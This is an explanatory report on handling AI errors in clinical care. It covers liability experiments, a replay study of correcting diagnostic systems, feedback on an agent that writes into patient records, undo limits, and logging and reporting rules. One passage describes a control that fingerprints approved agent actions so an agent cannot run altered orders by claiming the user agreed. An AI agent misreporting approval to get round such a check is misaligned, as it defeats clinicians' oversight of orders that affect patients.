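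One physician wanted to give the tool feedback to improve its advice but feared what a ticked box might mean in a lawsuit: "I don't know how this all goes down." Another would give it only text that was already in the medical notes. A third would email the medical director about an error instead of using the feedback button, because she didn't want to become liable for errors she failed to catch. If many doctors feel this way, those required to give a reason for dismissing advice will write whatever is safest instead of their real reason.

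The study is small, the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and nobody used a working tool. It is good evidence of what doctors fear, but it can't show how courts would treat their clicks. The physicians also said they would be more comfortable if they could see professional guidelines and the hospital's own policy next to the AI's advice, and if they knew whom to call about a doubtful output. The doctor quoted in the paper's title said she would feel much safer prescribing if she had consulted the patient's specialist and written that down.

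### How jurors judge a refusal

The endocrinologist who disagreed with the AI about a thyroid lump had reason to worry about a lawsuit. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that departing from AI advice counts against a doctor when the patient is harmed.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality and were being sued. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain:

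- When the description didn't mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI had missed the bleed too, half did.
- When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters did.

Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when they were told how often the AI is wrong. Where the AI had also missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when participants learned how often its negative results are wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also made participants more lenient when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist. A doctor who had dismissed a true sepsis alert could tell the court that 95 of every 135 such alerts are false, but only if her hospital had measured this.

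Courts also see a biased sample of dismissals. The 88 patients on Ward A whose false alerts staff dismissed have nothing to sue about, so only the other 12 could lead to a case. A doctor who is right in 88% of her dismissals may still face a jury that hears only about one she got wrong.

A follow-up experiment tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% decided that the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after the warning.

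This gives hospitals another reason to have radiologists read the scan before they see the AI's markings. But the second reading in the story didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. A department could adopt double reading to look careful in court while its doctors rush through both readings. AJMC (2026) notes that the results may not predict real verdicts and that nobody knows whether double reading would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

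Legal scholars had feared the opposite problem, that malpractice law would punish doctors for following AI when its advice departs from standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 American adults were:

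| | AI had recommended the same dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Doctor gave a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

A doctor lost 0.42 points for going against the AI, whichever dose she gave, and 0.29 points for giving a non-standard dose. If she rejected standard advice, she lost both amounts. When the advice was non-standard, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so accepting and rejecting it looked about equally reasonable.

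The researchers put the same story to 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. They also rated a doctor who rejected standard advice lower (5.31) than one who accepted it (6.03). Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care. This may overstate the incentive, since every average was on the reasonable side of the scale and the study covered a single invented case. All the participants also knew that the patient had been harmed, while a doctor deciding on a dose has to consider how likely harm is.

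Still, the experiments agree with one another, and they matter for the design of alerts. Dismissing an alert is hard for a doctor who expects to defend the decision in court, even if the button takes one second to press. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiments, argues that this leads to needless scans and worry for patients. A hospital can promise staff in writing that it will use their reasons for dismissing alerts to fix the alerts and not to discipline staff, but it may not be able to keep those reasons out of a lawsuit. A short note of what the doctor found when she examined the patient is likely to protect her better than a reason picked from a list, and it also helps the next person who treats the patient.

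## Does correcting the system make the patient's care safe again?

Correcting the system does not by itself make the patient's care safe again, because the correction may change only what is on the screen. Suppose an agent that drafts orders proposes ibuprofen for a man whose kidney disease makes the drug risky. His doctor could correct the error in four places, and each correction leaves something else to check.

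| What the correction changes | Example | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The output on the screen | The doctor deletes ibuprofen from the draft | Whether the agent has already sent the order |
| The patient's record and orders | She cancels the order and adds kidney disease to his list of conditions | Whether a nurse has already given him a dose |
| The system's later advice on this patient | She tells the agent about his kidneys and it suggests a different painkiller | Whether it also adjusts the doses of his other drugs |
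| The model that everyone uses | The developer makes it look for kidney disease before suggesting painkillers | Whether the new version makes new mistakes |

One of these changes doesn't automatically bring about the others. If the doctor only deletes the draft, the record still doesn't mention kidney disease, and the next doctor may get the same suggestion. In the London case of the false diabetes diagnosis, the correction never reached the record because a staff member saved the wrong version.

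### Correcting a system partway through a hospital stay

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen and colleagues tested whether correcting a system makes its later advice on the same patient safe. Their method, ClinTraj, replays a patient's case step by step. They used 300 cases: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 written teaching cases. At each step, usually a day with new test results, the AI system received only its own earlier decisions and what clinicians could have known by then, excluding the real doctors' opinions and plans. It then gave a diagnosis, recommended tests and treatment, and advised whether to discharge the patient.

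Runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis often included unsafe advice along the way. At least one earlier decision could have caused moderate or severe harm in 55% of these runs for the Chinese patients, 76% for the American patients and 40% for the teaching cases. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent.

For the correction experiment, the researchers went back to the first serious error in a run, as identified by an AI judge. They froze everything up to that point and let the same system continue for two more steps in four different ways:

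- with no feedback
- with a bare rejection, which told it only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider
- with a structured correction, which stated the problem, the right action and the reason
- with the same correction written as ordinary prose.

An AI model, not a doctor, drafted these corrections from the faulty decision, the AI judge's description of the error and the information available at the time. Groups of three people with clinical backgrounds then rated 150 of the errors and what followed, without knowing which feedback the system had received. Senior physicians settled the large disagreements.

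| Measure | What it means | After a bare rejection | After a structured correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | The original error is gone at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Defensible recovery | The error is gone at the next step, and the new decision is at least defensible, with nothing potentially unsafe in it | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New harm | A potentially unsafe problem, unrelated to the original error, appears within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

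The raters called advice "potentially unsafe" when they saw a credible risk of moderate or severe harm from following it or from not taking a step it left out.

Rejecting an output without explaining the error had almost no effect. Systems that received no feedback dropped the error in 24.0% of cases, almost as often as those that a user had only told to reconsider. A reject button may therefore protect the patient from one output but leave the system just as likely to repeat the error. When a system advises on the same patient day after day, letting users explain the error seems to matter more than letting them reject the output. The explanation doesn't need to follow a form, since the prose version resolved 72.6% of the errors.

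Chen and colleagues also report a "safe recovery" rate of 39.6% after structured corrections. This is lower than the 56.0% rate for defensible recovery, which covers only the next step, because safe recovery also requires that no new potentially unsafe problem appears at the step after that. So in about 16 of every 100 errors, the correction seemed to work at first, but such a problem appeared one step later.

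Out of 100 errors that received a structured correction, the systems recovered safely from about 40. They fixed another 21 but then made a new, potentially unsafe mistake. They also fixed 13 but still reached a decision that wasn't defensible, and they failed to fix the other 26. A doctor who checks only whether the original error is gone would be satisfied in 74 cases, but only about 40 of those ended safely.

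### Why new dangers follow a correction

The corrections themselves rarely caused the problem, since the raters thought that only 9% of them introduced a risk. The researchers suspect that the systems kept relying on a correction after new results had made it outdated. Suppose a system recommends sending home a man with chest pain, and a doctor rightly tells it to keep him in hospital and give blood thinners for a likely heart attack. The next day he starts to bleed from the stomach, which makes the blood thinners dangerous, but the system still recommends them.

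Some evidence supports this explanation. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21% of the new problems after a structured correction and 13% after a bare rejection. By a rough calculation, though, they account for only about 4 of the 10.5 extra percentage points of new harm (21% of 30.2 is 6.3, and 13% of 19.7 is 2.6). New harm may also be more common because a system that changes its plan makes more new decisions than one that repeats its old plan, so it has more chances to go wrong. The size of the increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 19.1 points.

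Correcting the system was still much better than rejecting its output. But the doctor should also check the next two or three outputs closely and say how long her correction applies (for example, "until we have tomorrow's scan").

### What a replay can't show

In a replay, the system's advice can't affect the patient. If a corrected system recommended a test that the real doctors hadn't done, no result was available, and if it recommended a new drug, nobody could see whether the patient improved. The raters therefore judged the harm they could foresee rather than actual outcomes. The systems also continued alone after a single correction, while a doctor on a ward could step in again at the next mistake.

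The raters often disagreed about harm, and their agreement scored 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They confirmed only 84 of the 150 errors as real. The pattern held for those 84. Defensible recovery was 36 points more common after a structured correction than after a rejection, and new harm was 11 points more common.

The percentages may not apply to corrections from other sources or to the best systems. The raters considered 72% of the AI-drafted corrections clinically valid. A doctor who has examined the patient might write better corrections, or worse ones if she is in a hurry. Most of the errors came from fairly small models that the researchers ran on their own computers. They tested the strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, only on the Chinese cases.

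A hospital also shouldn't rely on a second AI to check whether corrections have worked. On the Chinese cases, the AI judge rated 86% of the errors as resolved by structured corrections, while the clinical raters put the figure at 74%. The AI judge also put the rate of new harm at 45%, compared with the raters' 28%.

### Notes that doctors have to fix

Clinicians who use note-writing tools have something to correct after almost every visit. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) analysed 2,267 passages written between 2023 and 2025 in four Reddit communities for clinicians. Contributors described adding missing details and dates, removing invented content and shortening long histories. One had to reread whole notes because the tool kept confusing "he" and "she". Some could correct the note by speaking to the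 tool.

They also explained why errors remain in notes. One contributor said that every note needs careful review but doesn't always get it, and another said that pay based on productivity discourages proofreading. The tool may drop a small detail when a patient is talkative, and an omission is harder to notice than a wrong word because nothing on the page looks odd.

The study can't show how often any of this happens, because nobody verified the accounts and most of the search terms paired a product's name with a word such as "error" or "hallucination", which favours complaints. One contributor had never come across a hallucination. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, cite a study by Asgari and colleagues in which the hallucination rate was only 1.47%, but nearly half of the hallucinations were clinically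 major.

Many of these tools aren't connected to the patient's record, so clinicians copy the text across, sometimes section by section. If a doctor corrects a drug name in the tool after copying the note, the record still contains the error. Another contributor pointed out that the tools handle narrative text well but usually don't fill in the record's separate data fields. A doctor might restore a missing penicillin allergy in the note and still get no warning when she prescribes penicillin, because the prescribing software checks the allergy list, not the note.

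### Outlines in radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan, and planning software uses the outlines to calculate the dose. *Toward a human‐centric co‐design methodology for AI detection of differences* (Heising, Verhaegen and colleagues, 2025) identifies automatic outlining as the main widespread use of AI in radiotherapy. Redrawing a wrong outline is simple, but it protects the patient only if somebody also recalculates the plan.

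Radiotherapy usually takes many sessions, so a late correction can still help. Suppose a patient is due to have 25 sessions, and after the fifth a doctor notices that the software drew the edge of the bowel in the wrong place. A new plan can change the remaining 20 sessions but can't remove the radiation the bowel has already received, so the physicist has to estimate that dose and allow for it in the plan.

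Heising and colleagues designed a screen for catching treatment errors between sessions. An AI model compares the radiation measured during a session with what the plan predicted, and classifies any difference. If its certainty is low, the screen prompts the physicist to investigate. She then has separate options for reviewing the AI's finding and for deciding what to do next. This is sensible because she may find that the software has misclassified a problem that still needs action. Four experts tried a simulated version and liked it, but it hasn't yet prevented an error in a real patient.

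### An agent inside the patient's record

Shah and colleagues describe what happened to users' complaints about Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to a consultation and turns it into entries in the patient's record, such as a new diagnosis or prescription. Canvas Medical makes both the agent and the record system, and four of the paper's nine authors work there.

Hyperscribe works in four stages. It transcribes the conversation, picks out what should go into the record, fills in details such as the dose of a drug, and creates the entry. It repeats this for each new stretch of audio and can revise its earlier entries. If the patient mentions near the end that she stopped a drug last year, Hyperscribe can correct what it wrote ten minutes earlier. The doctor may already have read that entry, though, so the screen should mark anything that changes afterwards.

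Between September and December 2025, users sent 107 comments during or after real consultations. Some raised more than one issue.

| Subject | Comments | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or thin entries, such as a one-sentence treatment plan | 42 | It restructured how the agent detects instructions, and let users customise entries |
| Starting, pausing and stopping | 22 | It added permanent play, pause and stop buttons and a status display |
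| Too much or too little detail | 18 | It let users give examples of the notes they want |
| Statements attributed to the wrong person | 8 | It rewrote one set of instructions and changed the speech recognition |
| Praise | 26 | Nothing |

One doctor reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Because the system stores the result of each stage, the engineers could trace the error to one stage's vague instructions about who was speaking, and they changed only that stage. They received only two comments about misattribution after the fix. Another user couldn't stop a paused recording without resuming it first, a fault that no test of the finished notes would have revealed.

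The team's list of complaint outcomes includes six software improvements and seven cases of "customer education", where it decided the agent was working as designed and explained this to the user. These decisions may often be right, but a vendor has an interest in how it classifies complaints about its own product.

The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while praise rose from 14% to 45%. This is encouraging, but each month's figures are probably based on a few dozen comments at most, all from early adopters. Some of the fall in reported errors could also be due to users who gave up on the agent and stopped complaining.

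Tests before release suggest another explanation for part of the improvement. The team ran seven versions on 823 cases, most of them from real consultations, and scored the notes against criteria that clinicians had written for each case. The first four versions, which included new instructions and a new structure, all had median scores of 83% or 84%. The largest measured gain, to about 95%, came when the team switched to newer language models from outside suppliers, not from users' corrections. The engineers' fixes may still have solved the problems users complained about, because a few misattributed sentences would barely change the median score.

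Fixing the agent also didn't correct the notes it had already written. Someone still needs to remove the father's illness from his daughter's record. Because the engineers knew which stage had failed, a practice could search the stored logs for other patients affected by the same error.

### Approval for one exact action

It's safer to catch an agent's mistake before it acts than to correct it afterwards. A preview should show the doctor every change the agent is about to make, including messages to other staff and orders it will cancel. "Metoprolol 50 mg → 100 mg" is much easier to check than "update medication".

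The agent must then do exactly what the preview showed. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, built this rule into an agent that queries a company's business data. When the user approves an action, separate software stores a fingerprint of the action and all its details. If the agent then changes anything, such as the date range, it needs new approval. The agent can't bypass this check by reporting that the user agreed, because the software controls what runs.

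In a hospital, the fingerprint would cover the patient, drug, dose, route, timing and duration. A doctor's approval of amoxicillin for one patient would then not apply to the next patient on the list, or to twice the dose.

The prototype passed all ten tests with deliberate faults, such as changed details and a failure to save its progress, and took no unapproved action outside the system. But ten tests are few, and the agent could only read the company's data. A hospital would need a further safeguard, because an order can stay the same while the patient's condition changes. If a doctor approves potassium tablets at nine o'clock and a blood test at ten shows that the patient already has too much potassium, the fingerprint will still match because the order has not changed. Approval should therefore lapse after a set time, or as soon as a relevant result arrives.

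Doctors who have to approve every action separately can start approving out of habit, the way they close alerts. If an agent drafts 15 orders for a new patient, the doctor might approve the routine blood tests together and each high-risk drug on its own.

### When undo comes too late

Undo works well on drafts. Once other people have acted on an order, cancelling it does less and less:

| When the doctor notices the wrong order | What cancelling it does | What else someone has to do |
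|---|---|---|
| Before she approves it | Removes it | Check whether the agent has already told anyone about it |
| After the pharmacy has received it | Withdraws it if the pharmacist sees the cancellation in time | Ring the pharmacy if the drug is dangerous |
| After the drug has reached the ward | Removes it from the nurse's list | Tell the nurse and take the drug away |
| After the patient has taken it | Prevents the next dose | Examine the patient, treat any harm and tell her what happened |

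A short delay before the agent sends an order would give the doctor time to change her mind. Five minutes would be harmless for a routine cholesterol prescription but too long for an adrenaline injection.

Notes are hard to take back because clinicians reuse them. A wrong diagnosis may pass from a consultation note into a referral letter and from there into another hospital's record. Undoing the first entry doesn't change the copies, and the other hospital may send the diagnosis back in its next letter. Someone has to find out who received the note and send them a correction.

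Undo can also cause harm if it reverses too much. Suppose an agent changes a patient's drug list at eight in the morning, and at ten another doctor stops his blood thinner because he is bleeding. If undo restores the list as it was before eight, the blood thinner goes back on it. Undo should reverse only what the agent did. If someone has since changed the same entry, it should ask the doctor using it to decide.

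### Learning from users' corrections

Engineers at Canvas Medical read the comments and changed the agent by hand. A developer could instead retrain its model on users' edits. Users already make these edits during normal work, and the edits reflect local patients and reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. If doctors at one hospital keep correcting the same abbreviation, the model can learn what it means there.

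But the model would also learn the doctors' mistakes. In an earlier example, a doctor made 39 wrong decisions with a system that was wrong in 50 of its 1,000 recommendations. Suppose the developer retrains the system on her decisions and it learns to copy them perfectly. On similar patients, it would then make 39 errors instead of 50. But all 39 would match her own judgement, so she would approve them and no longer override any of the system's errors.

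If she had rejected more correct recommendations and ended with 58 wrong decisions, the retrained system would be worse than the original. Pooling many doctors' edits would cancel out individual slips but not the mistakes most of them share.

Many edits also have nothing to do with errors. The clinicians in the Reddit study often shortened the patient's history because they preferred less detail. A model that learns from such edits to write shorter notes may start leaving out important details. Hyperscribe's custom instructions avoid part of this problem, because one doctor's preferences don't change everyone else's notes.

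Before retraining, the developer should have experts check a sample of the edits against later test results or diagnoses. The developer also needs a fixed set of test cases whose answers don't come from users' edits. Otherwise, the model will score well for repeating users' mistakes. Building such a test takes a lot of time. The 20 clinicians who wrote and checked the criteria for Hyperscribe spent 919 hours, including training. They found treatment plans especially hard to capture, so such a test may be weakest on the decisions that can do the most harm.

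A retrained model may pass its tests and still get worse later, as patients and treatments change. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of healthcare agents and found that about 98% had no way to detect such drift. These were research papers, and products in use may be better equipped.

The developer should release a retrained model to a few clinics first and keep the old version ready. If the new version is worse, switching back takes minutes, but finding the patients who received its advice in the meantime takes much longer and is possible only if the hospital stored the version number with each output.

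## What should be recorded about an error and the recovery from it?

A hospital can store a version number with each output only if someone set this up before staff began using the system. Other documents must also exist by then, above all a list of expected errors and how to recover from each. After an error, staff write a different kind of document, describing what happened to a particular patient and what they did about it.

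The plan and the incident record are useful for checking each other. If the plan relies on nurses noticing a frozen sepsis score within ten minutes, and an incident record shows that they took six hours, the hospital knows its plan was wrong.

### Foreseeable errors and the risk file

Manufacturers of medical devices usually document foreseeable errors according to ISO 14971, an international standard for risk management. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The manufacturer describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then traces the events by which each hazard could hurt someone. It estimates the risks, compares them with limits set in advance, reduces those that are too high and checks that the reductions work. The manufacturer records all of this in a risk management file and has to keep the file up to date while the product is in use.

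Manufacturers often split the probability of harm in two. P1 is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that this situation then hurts someone:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

One dangerous situation with the sepsis alert is treating a patient who doesn't have sepsis. In the earlier example, staff who could close alerts with one click acted on 7 false alerts per 1,000 patients, so P1 is 0.007. If the treatment harms one in 50 such patients, P2 is 0.02 and the alert harms about 1.4 patients in 10,000 this way. When staff had to give a written reason for dismissing an alert, they acted on 25 false alerts per 1,000 patients, which raises the harm to 5 patients in 10,000. A risk file written for the first design would therefore be wrong for the second, even though the software is the same.

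ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. A safer design comes first, then protective measures such as alarms, then information and training for users. By this ranking, relying on the doctor to notice an error is the weakest safeguard, so a manufacturer that could make its software reject a blood result in the wrong unit shouldn't rely on a warning in the manual.

### Whether users can recover

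IEC 62366-1, the companion standard for usability, defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The manufacturer lists the situations in which use errors could cause harm, tries early designs on users and tests the finished interface. It records the plans and results in the usability engineering file.

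FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users for the final test. If one nurse in ten would fail to find the pause button, a test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of including at least one who fails (1 − 0.9^15). If one in 20 would fail, the chance falls to 54%. A test with no failures is therefore reassuring about common problems but not about rare ones.

Wrong outputs can be missing from both files. A nurse who follows a convincing false alert has arguably made no use error, since she used the alert as the manufacturer intended. A manufacturer could therefore pass its usability test without showing participants a wrong output. The test should include planted errors that participants have to notice and recover from.

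Neither standard is a law, though following them is the usual way for manufacturers to meet device regulators' requirements. A hospital can write a shorter version for its own staff:

| Foreseeable error | How staff notice it | How they recover | Fallback | Test before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sepsis alert stops receiving new data | The time next to the score turns red after an hour | A nurse reassesses the affected patients and reports the fault | Staff check every patient on a schedule | Trainers cut the data feed to a practice version and time how long nurses take to notice |
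| The note-writing tool leaves out an allergy | The screen shows the allergy list next to the draft | The doctor restores the allergy and checks any prescriptions written since | The doctor writes the note | Doctors review drafts, some with an allergy removed |
| An agent drafts an order for the wrong patient | The preview shows the patient's name, age and photograph | The doctor cancels the order and finds out whether anyone acted on it | The doctor enters orders by hand | Doctors review a batch of orders that includes one for the wrong patient |

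The hospital should decide what counts as passing before it runs the test. If 12 of 15 nurses notice the dead data feed in time, a manager who wants to start on Monday may call that a success. On a ward where one nurse works alone at night, the same result means that one such fault in five would not be noticed in time.

### What early clinical studies should report

Tests with invented patients can't reveal everything, so the first studies in real clinics are another chance to learn how a system fails. In 2022, Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting such studies, with 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

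Under DECIDE-AI, researchers should explain how they defined and identified significant errors. They should list the errors that came from the system's recommendations, the supporting software or hardware, and users. For each error, they should give the rate, the apparent cause, the possible effect on patient care and whether it could be corrected. They should also report how often users agreed with the system, why users departed from its advice, and any changes to the system during the study, including when and why they were made.

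This is more than most hospitals record, and the dates of changes are especially useful. If there are fewer errors in the sixth week, readers can check whether the developer replaced the model in the fifth. But saying that an error "could be corrected" doesn't cover what happened to the patient. A study could report that doctors can easily delete a wrong drug from a draft without reporting whether any patient had already taken it.

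DECIDE-AI is a guideline for publishing studies, and a hospital that buys a finished product may never run one. After the purchase, the law determines which records must be kept.

### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and monitor how it works in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least record when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The article sets no such minimum for sepsis alerts, so a developer might log the time of each alert without the blood results behind it and argue that this is enough.

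Article 19 requires the developer to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the hospital. Six months is long enough to investigate a bad reaction to a drug, but a tumour that an image reader missed may not be found until the next screening two years later. A hospital that wants to investigate such errors has to keep the logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

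Both duties cover only the logs that the developer or hospital controls. Often the hospital will hold the record of who clicked what, while the developer's server holds the input and output. If the two use different patient numbers, or their clocks differ by a few minutes, nobody may be able to match the records. The contract should settle how to match them before the first error occurs.

When a hospital identifies a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to tell the developer immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the developer must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. It must also investigate and take corrective action, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Hospitals would do well to follow the same rule, because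 an engineer who repairs a data feed can easily erase the evidence of what was wrong with it. She should save a copy before starting the repair.

For medical devices, Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only incidents that breach laws protecting fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Reports of physical harm fall under medical device law. Articles 12 and 19, like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, don't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

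### Reports about devices that harm patients

Device law already applies. It puts most of the work on manufacturers, though American hospitals have duties of their own:

| Who reports | What | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospital | A death to which a device may have contributed | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US hospital | A serious injury to which a device may have contributed | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
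| Manufacturer selling in the US | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | The FDA | Usually 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Manufacturer selling in the EU | Incidents that led or might have led to death or a serious decline in health | The national authority | 15 days, or 10 after a death or an unexpected serious decline |

Individual doctors and patients in the US may report incidents to the FDA but don't have to. In Europe, manufacturers already have to report them to national authorities. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* links this duty to the launch of the incident module in EUDAMED, the EU's device database, but the module mainly gives manufacturers a common place to report.

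These rules leave large gaps for AI. They don't cover software that isn't a medical device, which may include note-writing tools. American hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that somebody caught in time. Hospitals can also report only the errors they recognise. If software fails to flag a patient's sepsis and she dies, her doctors may attribute the death to the disease and never ask why the software missed it.

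### The American rule on user feedback

A separate American rule concerns the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts, so nearly all have it.

ONC's guide to the rule, *Decision support interventions* (2024), explains that certified software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, such as a reminder based on a published guideline. Selected staff must be able to export the feedback in a form that a computer can process. Each entry must contain at least:

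- the alert or advice
- the action the user took
- the user's feedback, if any
- the user, the date and the location.

These fields would be a good start for an override log, but the requirement doesn't extend to "predictive" decision support, the category for machine learning. So a hospital can export what doctors thought of a simple flu vaccine reminder, but its software may not be able to do the same for an AI sepsis alert. The fields also don't cover whether the advice was wrong, whether it hurt anyone or what happened next.

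On 28 October 2026 ONC published HTI-5, a revision of its certification rules that takes effect on 28 December 2026. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the revision as a way to reduce the burden on developers and healthcare providers. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, HTI-5 keeps the feedback requirement and only moves it to another paragraph, and the requirement still covers only evidence-based advice.

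The revision does remove two other requirements that mattered for recovery. Developers of certified software had to provide space for a plain description of each predictive tool, including its known risks, when staff shouldn't use it and how often the developer corrects its performance. They also had to analyse and reduce the risks of any predictive tool they supplied, including risks to safety and reliability. For a tool that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device, this may have been the closest thing to a legally required risk file.

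Developers had reported that most clinical users didn't engage with the descriptions. This is plausible, because a doctor seeing a patient has little reason to read about training data. It is a weaker argument for removing the information altogether, because the much smaller group of staff who choose and monitor a hospital's software also need it.

Developers may keep the functions anyway. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains that many removed capabilities will now depend on contracts, and advises healthcare providers to review theirs. During the consultation, some commenters warned that functions could return as paid extras. A hospital could negotiate for the feedback export to cover predictive tools too, and for every entry to include the model's version and output.

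### Voluntary guidance for hospitals

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It recommends that hospitals treat AI errors like other threats to patient safety, and gives unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp drop in performance after an update as examples. It also recommends that hospitals record both harm and near misses in their existing incident systems, and agree with the vendor on how to share information about faults and updates.

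The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI errors confidentially to an independent organisation that can warn others without naming the hospital that reported the error. One route is a Patient Safety Organization, a federally listed body that collects such reports. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI want reporting to remain voluntary, partly because they fear regulation would hold back innovation. They don't specify which facts a report should contain, so two hospitals could follow the guidance and produce records that can't be compared.

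The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) had already gone further. It asks whether independent reviewers can see who used the system, what they did on the screen and how they reached a decision from its output. It also asks about patterns of harm, whether every update is documented with test results, and procedures for sharing corrective actions with other health systems. Another question is whether patients can report problems themselves through a channel free of business interests.

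Those questions cover much of what a recovery record needs. But the checklist is an early version, and the Coalition for Health AI doesn't expect every practice on it to be feasible yet. A hospital can also answer yes to "Is there a mechanism to detect patterns of patient harm?" even if its mechanism has never detected anything.

### Why record the recovery as well as the error

Suppose a doctor realizes she gave a patient antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert. She stops the drug and continues her round. The patient is now safe, so writing down what happened may seem like a waste of time.

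But the word "sepsis" may already be in a transfer note or a letter to the patient's family doctor. If a faulty blood result caused the alert, other patients on the same ward may be receiving antibiotics for the same reason. The fault may also return tomorrow. A record of only the error would help the hospital count such events, but it wouldn't show whether anybody had looked for copies of the diagnosis or for other affected patients.

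Other hospitals also benefit from these records. Suppose an update introduces the same fault at 40 hospitals and harms one patient at each every five days. If each hospital works alone and takes ten days to find the fault, the fault harms 80 patients in total. If one hospital finds it on the third day and a warning lets every hospital stop it by the fifth, it harms 40.

A fix can also fail, or lead to a new mistake as in the replays by Chen and colleagues. A record that ends with "corrected" would make such cases look like successes.

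A full record is needed only when an error may have affected a patient's treatment, and an automatic log is enough for the rest. This limits the workload, which is the main objection to keeping records. In the earlier example, staff on Ward A acted on 7 false alerts and dismissed 12 true ones, and the alert missed ten patients with sepsis. If a full record takes 20 minutes, records for these 29 patients would take less than ten hours. Records for all 135 alerts would take 45 hours, although most of the alerts did no harm, and would still leave out the ten missed patients. Staff could save more time by writing one record for a fault that affects many patients in the same way.

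Fear of blame is harder to deal with, because doctors already worry about how a court could interpret their clicks. It helps to separate the facts from the analysis. The facts of what happened to the patient belong in her medical record, and she has a right to know them. In the United States, federal law gives considerable protection against use in lawsuits to analysis that a hospital prepares for a Patient Safety Organization. It doesn't give the medical record that protection, and other countries have different rules.

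A good record can also protect the doctor. "Dr Lee wrongly treated a patient for sepsis" sounds like negligence, but if the record adds that the screen showed her a lactate level of 14.4 with no unit, the reader can see why she made the mistake.

An investigator needs the exact input to find out why a system went wrong, but that input is often sensitive. A log of every click also lets managers watch their staff. The hospital can limit who may open the log and replace names with codes, as long as a few people can reverse the codes to find the affected patients. Reports to outside bodies don't need names, but the recipient of an anonymous report may not be able to ask follow-up questions or notice that two reports describe the same event.

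Under-reporting is the strongest objection to using such records as statistics. Suppose one hospital has 15 AI errors in a year and records 12, while another has 30 and records three. Judged by its records, the first hospital looks four times as dangerous, although it had half as many errors. If managers reward low numbers, staff will record fewer errors, but the number of actual errors won't fall. To estimate the true rate, a hospital has to check a random sample of cases that nobody reported. Individual records are still useful for repairs, because an engineer can start work from one well-described fault.

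### Do such records lead to repairs?

The FDA's MAUDE database, the largest public collection of device incidents, holds the mandatory and voluntary reports that the agency receives. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, which covers 14 years of reports, a report lists the device and its manufacturer, the dates of the event and the report, and whether the event was a malfunction, an injury, a death or something else. A free-text field describes what happened, and another holds the manufacturer's comments and any follow-up.

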